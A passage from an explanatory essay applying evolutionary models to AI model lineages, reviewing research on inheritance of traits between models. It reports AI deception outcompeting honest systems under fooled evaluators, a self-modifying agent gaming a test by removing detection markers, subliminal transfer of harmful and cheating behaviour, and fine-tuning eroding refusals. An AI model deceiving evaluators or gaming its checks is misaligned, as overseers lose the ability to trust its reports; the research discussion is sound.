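Heredity accounts for the difference. In this example the slope b of derivatives on parents is 0.5, so half of a difference between parents is passed on to their derivatives, and half of 0.067 is 0.033. Animal breeders do the same calculation with the breeder's equation, R = Sh², which multiplies the advantage of the animals chosen for breeding (S) by heritability (h²) to get the improvement in the next generation (R).

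Both versions are correct. The original suits questions about which models developers prefer, while the alternative shows how much of that preference reaches the next generation. But a claim that selection accounts for a certain share of a change means little unless we know which version of the equation was used to calculate it.

### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is a form of bookkeeping, and critics whom Frank quotes call it a tautology. They compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology but doesn't dismiss it for that reason. He replies that much of statistics consists of rewriting one quantity as the sum of several others, which is valuable for what it reveals. *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) similarly treats the equation as a way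 to separate selection from other influences, not as a formula for predicting them.

The Price equation cannot predict evolution on its own because it covers only one step. To calculate the next step for the three invented models, we have to assume their derivatives' fitness. If each derivative leaves as many offspring as its parent did, the next selection term is 0.048. If developers choose by sycophancy, so that fitness is always 50 times the current sycophancy rate, the term is 0.061. Both assumptions fit the first generation exactly. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* credits Lewontin with first noticing that the equation alone cannot predict how a population changes over time.

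The equation also needs a parent for every model. A merge is manageable, since each parent can take credit for a fraction of it. A model trained from scratch has no parent, and Frank describes an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith for such cases. If a share p of the new generation has no parents, the total change is

(1 − p) × (the usual Price change) + p × (newcomers' average − old average).

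If ten new models with a sycophancy rate of 0.5 join the 60 derivatives in the table, the average falls only to 0.386. The extension works if the new models have no parents. But most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, so many that appear new are probably unrecorded derivatives, and counting them as new would hide both selection and redesign. Missing trait measurements are also a problem. In the Mistral family that Horwitz and colleagues studied, few models had a known test score.

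Even with perfect records, a positive selection term can arise by luck, so it does not show that developers wanted the trait. If 60 developers had each picked one of the three models at random, the term would typically have been about 0.021 above or below zero. The value of 0.067 is about three times that, so luck is an unlikely explanation, provided the developers chose independently.

Nor does the equation separate a trait that attracted developers from one that came along with it. Suppose models A, B and C also differ in programming ability, y. Statisticians can fit fitness to both traits at once,

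w = β₁z + β₂y + remainder,

which splits the selection term into β₁Var(z)/w̄, the direct effect of sycophancy, and β₂Cov(y, z)/w̄, the effect of its association with programming. If developers care only about programming, β₁ is zero and the whole 0.067 comes through the association. In Sober's terms there is selection *of* sycophantic models but selection *for* programming ability. Three models are too few for this, because if programming ability rises in step with sycophancy, no calculation can tell the two apart. Even with more models, the regression would miss any attraction that nobody had measured.

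Hendrycks acknowledges part of the problem in his technical appendix, where he adopts stricter conditions from Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help cause the difference in reproduction, and offspring must retain the variation without a bias in how they develop. Fine-tuning that pushes derivatives in one direction looks like such a bias. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection can still operate when they fail. In that case, though, they no longer guarantee which way the population will change.

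### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. A simple version follows from the Price equation when the trait z is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, so

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E[(w/w̄)Δw].

If offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the redesign term is zero. Average fitness then cannot fall, because a variance is never negative, and it rises faster when fitness varies more. In the invented population, where the models leave 10, 20 and 30 derivatives, the variance is 66.7 and average fitness rises from 20 to 23.3.

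Evolution reliably improves a population only while nothing else changes fitness, though people often take the theorem to mean that it always does. Suppose careless fine-tuning leaves every derivative half as attractive to developers as its parent. The selection term is still 3.3, but average fitness falls from 20 to 11.7. If skilful fine-tuning instead makes each derivative twice as fit as its parent, the average rises to 46.7, and only 3.3 of the 26.7 gained comes from selection.

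Mutations are small in most organisms, so the theorem can be a fair approximation over a few generations. The more offspring differ from their parents, the less we can learn from it about the total change.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris starts from the breakdown of Fisher's theorem and asks what would replace it if AI systems designed their own successors. In his model, every possible program is a point on an infinite tree. Branches lead from it to the programs it might design, and each branch has a probability. Branches never rejoin, because a lineage has practically no chance of returning to an old design. The number of programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, though nearly all of those programs would crash or do nothing.

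In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. People do not control which successors a program designs, since that depends only on the program and the machine that runs it. The model therefore includes a simple form of Cowen's first ingredient, because people can allocate computing power to the systems that please them.

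A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose program A triples in its first generation, but its descendants only replace themselves. Program B just replaces itself at first, but its descendants double in every later generation. After five generations, A's lineage has 3 members and B's has 16. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent,

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows,

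where Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from one program. The exponent is the average growth factor per generation in the very long run. It is 1 for A and 2 for B.

Harris proves that a descendant never has a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects the best line of descent open to it. Branches whose exponent falls therefore shrink to nothing as a share of the population. In one of his examples, each program has a slightly better child and a slightly worse one, and the differences halve with every generation. The original program has a fitness of 1, and the best line approaches 2. A lineage that starts with the worse child always stays below 1. Eventually, only programs descended from the unbroken line of better children keep a lasting share of the population.

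None of this guarantees that fitness rises, since a tree may contain only bad branches. Harris gets a guarantee by adding a condition called locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach or approach. Once a good design appears, its locked copies keep multiplying at its full rate, so the design survives even if its other descendants are less fit.

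A weaker condition requires only that each program have a chance η of producing some child at least as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth but still lets average fitness go up and down. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking is not enough, because a new program can have so many children that they far outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though most of those children are useless.

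Harris then considers evaluators who can be fooled. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving its evaluators. Harris proves that the population reaches the maximum of both if the two abilities are inherited independently, locking holds, and fitness is bounded. For example, if capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, an honest program's fitness can reach 10 and a deceptive one's 13. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive lineage would outnumber the honest one by nearly 14 to 1 after ten generations.

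This conclusion follows largely from the model's assumptions that deception always benefits a system and never reduces its capability. If evaluators caught enough deceivers and cut off their computing, or if deception used up effort that would have brought more benefit elsewhere, the same reasoning would favour honesty. The proof does show that selection for capability does not eliminate deception when the two are independent. Very capable systems would also be deceptive, so choosing only the most capable ones would not help.

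Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though he notes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tasks. Under the theorem, bad programs become rare but are not eliminated, so even a population near maximum fitness could be dangerous if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

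### Three speeds of adaptation

Harris's theorems describe where a population ends up. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how fast the population gets there and what happens when the target is wrong.

Imagine many copies of an AI system that must each prepare for one of two jobs before anyone knows which job will be in demand. Job α is in demand with probability p and job β otherwise. Copies that prepared for the right job reproduce, and the rest leave no offspring. A lineage's inherited behaviour is f, the fraction of its members that prepare for α. If every member prepared for the likelier job, the lineage would die out the first time the other one came up. Long-run growth is highest when f equals p. A lineage with any other f loses growth of

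R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

per generation, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret. Near the best behaviour, halving the distance to it cuts regret to about a quarter.

Suppose p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One in 10,000 members of the population already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still have f = 0.4. The rest have a regret of 0.081, so they grow about 8 per cent less per generation than they could. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt.

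In Darwinian adaptation, each lineage passes on its behaviour unchanged, so the population improves only as the rare, well-adapted lineage replaces the others. Most of the time passes before that lineage becomes common. Its ratio to the rest of the population grows by about 8 per cent per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population.

Lamarckian adaptation is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who proposed before Darwin that animals pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. This is mostly untrue of animals; for example, a blacksmith's children are not born with strong arms. Language models do pass on what they learn in fine-tuning, because it changes the weights, which developers then copy. In Lo and Zhao's example, learning closes 10 per cent of the remaining distance to the best behaviour in each generation, and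 offspring inherit the improvement.

Agent-directed adaptation adds a search before learning. The system decides how many variants of itself to generate, with a minimum of one. Each variant closes a random fraction of the distance, up to half in this example, and an external evaluator keeps the best one.

The table gives the average number of generations until regret falls to a given share of its starting value, over 200,000 simulated histories.

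| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Each extra variant helps less than the one before, because even a perfect variant closes only half the distance. When variants cost money, there is a best number to generate, and it is lower for harder problems, where each attempt achieves less. When speed matters more than cost and variants can run in parallel, a system should generate as many as it can. Lo and Zhao compare this to OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

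The order of the three speeds depends on the assumptions. Agent-directed adaptation is faster than Lamarckian adaptation by construction, since it adds helpful changes to the same learning. Lamarckian adaptation has a faster long-run rate than Darwinian adaptation only if learning closes more than about 8 per cent of the distance per generation. That threshold matters less when good behaviour starts out rare. With learning at 5 per cent, Lamarckian adaptation would take at most about 45 generations to reach 1 per cent of the initial regret, far fewer than the 145 for Darwinian adaptation.

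The model also shows how redesign can limit selection. In the Darwinian case, one lineage replaces another, whereas in the Lamarckian case, the other lineages catch up before the well-adapted one can gain much share. By the formula for regret, its share would typically grow from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000, however long the process ran. Nearly all of the improvement would appear in the redesign term of the Price equation. If developers quickly copy good ideas into their own models, the industry as a whole may improve a lot with hardly any selection between lineages.

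### Searching for the wrong thing

In the comparison so far, search and learning always move towards the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. The system improves just as fast by the evaluator's measure, but it ends at the wrong behaviour and stays there, and more variants get it there sooner.

How bad this is depends on the evaluator's target. Suppose the right behaviour is 0.6 and the evaluator aims at 0.5. The regret of a lineage that starts at 0.4 falls from 0.081 to 0.020, but further search cannot reduce it below that. If the evaluator aims at 0.3 instead, regret rises to 0.192 while the measured score keeps improving.

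Selection can eventually correct the error, because lineages in the model reproduce according to real results rather than the evaluator's assessment. But the correction is slowest when the target is nearly right. With a target of 0.5, the well-adapted lineage has an advantage of only 0.020 per generation. Starting at one in 10,000, it would take roughly 460 generations to reach half the population, about four times as long as if its rivals had never learned anything.

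Lo and Zhao give a real case of a system that met its target in the wrong way. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system in which coding agents modify their own code, and successful versions become parents of later ones. One test checked whether agents falsely claimed to have used software tools. A descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false claims. The evaluation was already automatic, so Harris's remedy of removing people from evaluation would not have prevented this.

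### People who respond to what AI does

Harris models people as a fixed rule for allocating computing. A companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), lets people's responses change too, which comes closer to what Cowen asked for. AI systems in this model either spend resources on helping people or use everything to reproduce. Helping people in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals unless people favour it specifically, because the rivals also benefit when humans thrive.

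After a failure, people can choose which systems to restore. Systems in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can bring down many at once. Suppose a helpful lineage multiplies by 1.8 in a normal year and a self-directed one by 2, and a failure follows every three normal years. If people restore 80 per cent of the helpful systems and 10 per cent of the self-directed ones, the helpful lineage ends each cycle at 4.7 times its starting size and the self-directed one at 0.8 times. If people cannot tell them apart and restore 80 per cent of both, the self-directed lineage grows to 6.4 times its starting size, while the helpful one still grows to 4.7 times.

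Cowen was therefore right that people's preferences belong in the model, but those preferences favour helpful AI only under certain conditions. Lo and Zhao find that helpful AI loses its advantage if people judge too inaccurately or if AI systems can restore themselves. The advantage can also wear away because judging takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. The model has no contracts of the kind Cowen described, and its closest equivalent is a penalty for systems that people judge to be self-directed. When people judge imperfectly, too weak a penalty changes nothing, and too strong a penalty can favour systems that merely look compliant.

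### Which assumptions fit present development

The Price equation fits any population with known parents, including today's models. The other models fit less evenly.

Harris's assumption that people control fitness is close to the truth now, since companies decide which models get computing power and developers decide which ones to build on. His assumption that programs alone determine their successors describes a later stage. Harris notes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation, but engineers still set the aims and can reject the result. People therefore currently influence both the selection and redesign terms of the Price equation, whereas in Harris's model they influence only the selection term.

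His tree also leaves out merging, partial reuse of older systems and communication between systems. Merges and distillation are common today, so a good trait can reach a lineage that would otherwise have died out. For the same reason, the rule that exponents never rise along a line of descent may not hold. Locking has a rough counterpart in open-weight models, because people can keep them and go back to them, but it has none in closed models.

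Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian case is a reasonable sketch of fine-tuning. A company that trains several candidates and keeps the best is already carrying out their search step, and its engineers choose the number of variants. But in Lo and Zhao's model every variant moves towards the target, which is too optimistic. On Hugging Face, a randomly chosen fine-tune scores well below the best official version on general tests, although many of those fine-tunes had other purposes. Systems that set for themselves how widely to search are still mostly limited to self-improving AI, of which experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are early examples.

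The assumption that matters most for present development is that selection responds to real results. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection corrects a bad evaluator only because a well-adapted lineage already exists and reproduces by a different standard from the one that guides the search. When engineers tune a language model to do well on a public ranking and outside developers use the same ranking to choose what to build on, selection and redesign push towards the same target, and neither corrects the other.

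## Which behaviours related models share

If model families evolve by natural selection, related models should behave alike in predictable ways. Four predictions follow from heredity, variation and selection:

1. Close relatives share more behaviour than distant ones. Suppose a parent and child have a correlation of b on some trait, and each fine-tune changes the trait independently. Siblings are two links apart in the family tree and should have a correlation of b². First cousins are four links apart and should have b⁴. If b is 0.7, these are 0.49 and 0.24.
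2. Traits that nobody chose spread when they sit in a popular base model. A useless gene can become common because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, so that offspring usually inherit both. Geneticists call this closeness linkage and the resulting spread hitchhiking.
3. Traits that nobody maintains erode. Several kinds of cave fish have lost their sight over many generations, partly because blindness is no disadvantage in the dark.
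4. A population with few ancestors shares weaknesses. Irish farmers in the 1840s relied heavily on one variety of potato, and a single disease destroyed much of the crop.

Engineers would expect much of this without a theory of evolution, because derivatives start from copied weights and most developers use similar data and methods. Only the second prediction, in which a trait becomes more common because developers prefer the model that has it, requires selection. The first and third could hold even if every model had the same number of derivatives, and the fourth requires only a small number of base models, whatever made them popular.

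### Swapping the training data

Close relatives on Hugging Face have similar test scores, and *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) uses this to estimate a new model's performance from its relatives' scores. But developers who start from the same model may also fine-tune it on the same data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the sets of example instructions their developers had used to fine-tune them. They trained each base model on each set three times and measured 32 cognitive biases. One was anchoring, which a model shows if it recommends a larger budget after a question that happens to mention 74 per cent.

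Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions. The distance between two models' bias scores was on average 11 per cent smaller if they shared a base, and 4 per cent smaller if they shared an instruction set. The researchers had chosen OLMo and T5 because fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions, and most of the retrained models kept the direction of their base. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned also grouped by base model.

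So the base model has a real but modest influence, and chance matters too. When the researchers repeated the original fine-tuning as closely as their resources allowed, the resulting biases correlated only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the published versions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of copied weights from that of the pre-training data, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. To do that, someone would have to pre-train the same network twice on the same text, starting from different random weights. If fine-tunes of the two resulting networks were as similar to each other as fine-tunes of a single network, shared data would be enough to explain the resemblance.

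Base models have less influence on exactly when a model gives way to a user. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked this behaviour across 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages. In one scenario, a user says they put peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts, and asks whether they were wrong to do it. The researchers wrote the model's first answer, then compared how often the model changed it after the user disagreed and after the user made a neutral remark. Hermes-3 changed its answer 12 per cent of the time after a neutral remark and 94 per cent after disagreement, while the rates for Meta's own chat model, which has the same Llama 3.1 base, were 49 and 60 per cent.

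Huang and Cai repeated this with 240 scenarios and tested how well one model's pattern predicted that of a released relative. They computed

I = 1 − E₁/E₀,

where E₀ is the error when they predicted the released model's pattern only from the first model's answers without pressure, and E₁ is the error after they added the first model's own responses to pressure. In six released models, the preceding stage of the model's own training scored between 0.85 and 0.98 for responses to a stated opinion. The best sibling scored at most 0.44 and the base model at most 0.15.

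The first prediction therefore holds between a model and its immediate parent, but resemblance to the base nearly disappears within two or three stages. Siblings sometimes predicted more than the base did, although they are more distant relatives. Some siblings share an early stage of fine-tuning, and developers also train them by similar methods. The result also depends on the kind of training. For five models that developers made from the base using only reinforcement learning, the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94 on a wider set of responses. The value of b evidently varies between traits and training methods, so a single figure for how much models inherit would be misleading.

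### Traits that travel with a base model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Tokenizers designed mainly around English cut many other languages into far more pieces, and companies usually charge by the token. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured the extra cost as

P = tokens in the other language / tokens in English,

using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. For Tamil, P was 7.2 with Mistral 7B's tokenizer, 7.5 with Qwen2.5's and 3.6 with DeepSeek-V3's. Câmara founded a company that develops competing models, but anyone can repeat the counts, because the texts and tokenizers are public.

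Derivatives normally keep their parent's tokenizer, since replacing it means retraining the model's input layer. When developers moved from Mistral to Qwen, the new derivatives were as expensive to use in Tamil as the old ones, even though DeepSeek's tokenizer needed half as many tokens. Few developers probably chose Qwen for its Tamil costs, so this looks like hitchhiking. Each derivative has the trait because it was copied from the parent, and the trait is common because developers preferred Qwen.

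Most habits are easier to remove than a tokenizer. Suppose a share x₀ of models belong to a favoured lineage that leaves w times as many derivatives as the others. Every model in that lineage starts with an unwanted habit, and each fine-tune removes it with probability r. After t generations, the share of all models that have the habit is

h = (1 − r)ᵗ · x₀wᵗ / (x₀wᵗ + 1 − x₀).

The table shows the result if the favoured lineage starts with 10 per cent of models and leaves twice as many derivatives as the others.

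| Chance that a fine-tune removes the habit | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| 10% | 16% | 46% | 35% |
| 30% | 13% | 13% | 3% |

In the middle row, the habit peaks at 47 per cent in the sixth generation. It then declines because nearly every model already belongs to the favoured lineage, so only removal still has an effect. While the lineage is rare, the habit spreads only if w(1 − r) is greater than 1.

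An engineer who knew only the removal rate would predict a steady decline. A rise followed by a fall would be evidence of selection, as long as developers weren't adding the habit themselves. To test the formula, researchers would have to measure w, r and h for the same trait in a real model family. Câmara's tokenizer costs come closest to such a test, because r is nearly zero.

*One Leak Away* (2025) found that derivatives also inherit their base model's weakness to adversarial prompts. Prompts developed on unrelated base models worked less well. Those models had presumably learned from much of the same web text, so copied weights seem to matter more here than shared training data.

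*Model Medicine* (2026) found a weak point that fine-tuning barely changes. Switching off one component in the first layer of a Llama model lowered a score for the correct output by 17.6 in the base model and 17.4 in the chat version. For Qwen the figures were 18.3 and 18.1. No other component mattered nearly as much in either family. If developers build mostly on Qwen, most new models will depend on the same component, whether or not developers want that.

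### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through text that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the experiment:

1. Make a teacher by giving a model a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that tells it to love owls.
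2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Throw out any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the owl instructions.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A control student learns from number lists that the same model wrote without the owl instructions. If the first student names owls more often than the control does, the difference must come from the teacher's preference, since both students were fine-tuned on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found such differences for several animals. They also found that students could pick up traits from computer code and written-out reasoning, and that they could acquire a tendency towards harmful behaviour in the same way.

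The preference passed from teacher to student only when both had the same base model. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the original researchers, reports that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered number lists and repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds. The largest change they describe was in answers about politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student whose teacher had been told to love Trump named him in about 78 per cent. Yet a classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50.

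The effect was far from universal. Qwen students whose teachers had a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and Ministral 8B, a model from Mistral, showed almost no effect with either type of data.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism to explain why the base model matters. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The owl instructions shift the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, which makes the teacher more likely to mention owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those written numbers acquires a similar shift, and therefore the preference for owls. In a different base model,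 the shift that produces the preference affects the written numbers differently, so imitating the teacher's numbers doesn't produce the preference.

To test this, Blank and colleagues artificially shifted models to give them particular traits. A shift usually made a model better at predicting number lists it had written under the same trait. Giving OLMo its own version of the trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists, but the shifts did help between two OLMo models from the same family. On this account, subliminal learning requires copied weights but not selection.

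Two groups found that subliminal learning also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that a preference for cats passed on best through a LoRA adapter of rank 8 and a preference for eagles through one of rank 64, while full fine-tuning passed on neither. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning. The groups disagree about Llama 3.1, where only Blank and colleagues found the effect.

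Small differences in the system prompt also mattered. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. In tests, the student named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time with that prompt, but 0.9 per cent of the time with one that called it Qwen.

Dubiński and colleagues have since passed on more than simple preferences from one model to another. They trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27 to 44 per cent, while a control stayed at 27 per cent. In another experiment, they trained the students of a teacher that cheated at chess only on number lists. These students cheated in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. They learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the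 numbers alone, and companies often don't reveal these probabilities.

Students can pick up more than the teacher's exact preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also became more likely to choose traits similar to the teacher's, such as a related colour. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher was instructed to hate the trait. In text, however, students named crimson as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time if the teacher loved it and 3 per cent if the teacher hated it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits passed to students through a judge model's scores, though only in some combinations of trait and student.

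Turtel suggests that subliminal learning could spread traits through the population much faster than reproduction, because language models train on internet text. The experiments support the narrower claim that traits can spread between related models when a developer fine-tunes one on another's output, especially with a LoRA adapter. Pre-training a new model on web text starts from random weights and adjusts all of them, which is very different from the conditions in which the effect is reliable. Bacteria have a similar limit, since they incorporate DNA from close relatives more easily than from distant species.

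Researchers could look for subliminal spread outside the laboratory by training students with different base models on the same teacher's text. If all the students acquired a trait, the text probably contained visible traces of it. If only the students that shared the teacher's base model acquired it, subliminal learning would be the better explanation. Neither result would be evidence of selection unless the trait also made developers more likely to use the teacher's output.

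### What fine-tuning wears away

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Someone who later fine-tunes such a model on tax questions usually does nothing to preserve its refusals, so the third prediction implies that the refusals should weaken. Earlier studies reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that training on harmless data could partly remove safeguards.

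*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out had risen by at least 10 percentage points. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to 86 per cent in a Llama 3 model with light safety training, and to 60 per cent in one with much more. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) links this loss of safety to the length, tone and vocabulary of the examples.

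Neglect alone can't explain why refusals are so fragile. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also measured how the same 100 examples affected two other abilities the models had acquired in training, one involving science questions and the other news articles. Nobody maintained those abilities either, but they declined much less than refusals did. The prediction that neglected traits will decline is correct here, but it doesn't identify which ones will decline first.

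The fine-tuned models apparently still detect harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that a simple classifier, trained on the original model's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, could still do so in the fine-tuned models without retraining, even after refusals had weakened. Fine-tuning seems to disrupt the connection between detecting harm and refusing, which may be easier to break than the knowledge behind either.

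The plain explanation for the loss of refusals is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill because training on a new one changes the weights the old skill depended on. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss this way and adapts methods designed to prevent forgetting. Forgetting explains the experiments better than the comparison with cave fish does. Cave fish lost their sight as damaging mutations spread over many generations, whereas a model can lose its refusals in one short fine-tune, before selection can act.

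Refusals persist where developers do maintain them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that patterns of refusal and compliance were stable across releases in the same series. It attributes this more to the companies' training objectives than to model size or architecture. A company can train each release to refuse in much the same way, even if it changes the underlying model.

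Researchers could test whether selection also contributes to the loss by comparing sibling fine-tunes that are equally capable but refuse at different rates. If those that refuse less have more derivatives, developers are selecting against refusals, or against something that comes with them. If the siblings have similar numbers of derivatives, forgetting is enough to explain the loss. Researchers could also check whether refusals last longer in lineages whose developers publish safety tests, which would be evidence that testing protects refusals.

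### Mistakes in common

The fourth prediction is about many models failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, against 13 per cent by chance. For 71 models on a second set of questions, the rate was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent by chance.

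Related models had more errors in common. In the larger comparison, pairs from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither company nor architecture still agreed on about 40 per cent of their errors, 27 points above chance, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on a known relationship between the models.

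Accuracy had a large, separate effect on how often models agreed. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often in the larger comparison and 13 or 14 points more often in the smaller one. Coming from the same company added only 2 points in the smaller comparison. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that training models to follow instructions strengthens the trend.

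Similar results appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered questions about 300 writing systems and tended to wrongly attribute or deny the same features.

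Evolutionary biologists would call this convergence. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently because both swim fast. Developers favour accurate models, so selection could push separate families towards the same answers. But companies train on much of the same web text and use similar methods, which would produce shared errors even if nobody chose between the finished models.

Some evidence suggests that family has very little effect on how similar models' errors are when they face the same hard questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.69, even after the experimenters removed a general tendency related to the size of the answer. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within families than between them. Mistakes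 in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing the suspicious questions changed the models' average error by only about 5 per cent.

The design of a test can also make models look more alike than they are. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small Llama model. The weak pattern that remained seemed to come from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Two models that both favour option A will often choose the same wrong answer without sharing a false belief, which may explain part of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

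A better test would compare three kinds of pairs of equally accurate models: fine-tunes of the same base model, models trained separately on the same text, and models trained separately on different text. If only the first kind shared many errors, copied weights would be the cause. If the second kind shared as many as the first, shared training text would be enough to explain them. If the third kind also shared many errors, the cause would have to be the questions or the training methods.

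Shared errors matter whatever causes them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the difference is reasonable, because firms should often agree about who is unsuitable, but when one model misjudges an applicant, others are likely to make the same mistake.

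Using models from different companies may not provide enough variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measured the similarity of 38 models by how well their answers to everyday prompts compress together, after allowing for length and the characters used. Less similar pairs shared fewer wrong answers on ten other tests, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The measure does not depend on a family tree, so it can detect similarity from copying, distillation or separate training on similar data.

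### Models that misname their maker

Distillation can carry behaviour between companies, and one possible sign of it is a model that names the wrong developer when asked who made it. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models did this. Five named OpenAI at least once, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some models naming more than one. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already reported that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese.

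A model might misidentify its developer because that developer trained it on a rival's answers. But people post conversations with chatbots on the web, and a model trained on those pages could learn to say that OpenAI made it even if nobody intended to distil ChatGPT. Both explanations predict that models will name the most prominent companies most often. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found models that identified themselves as Claude, and noted that the models may have invented some of these answers.

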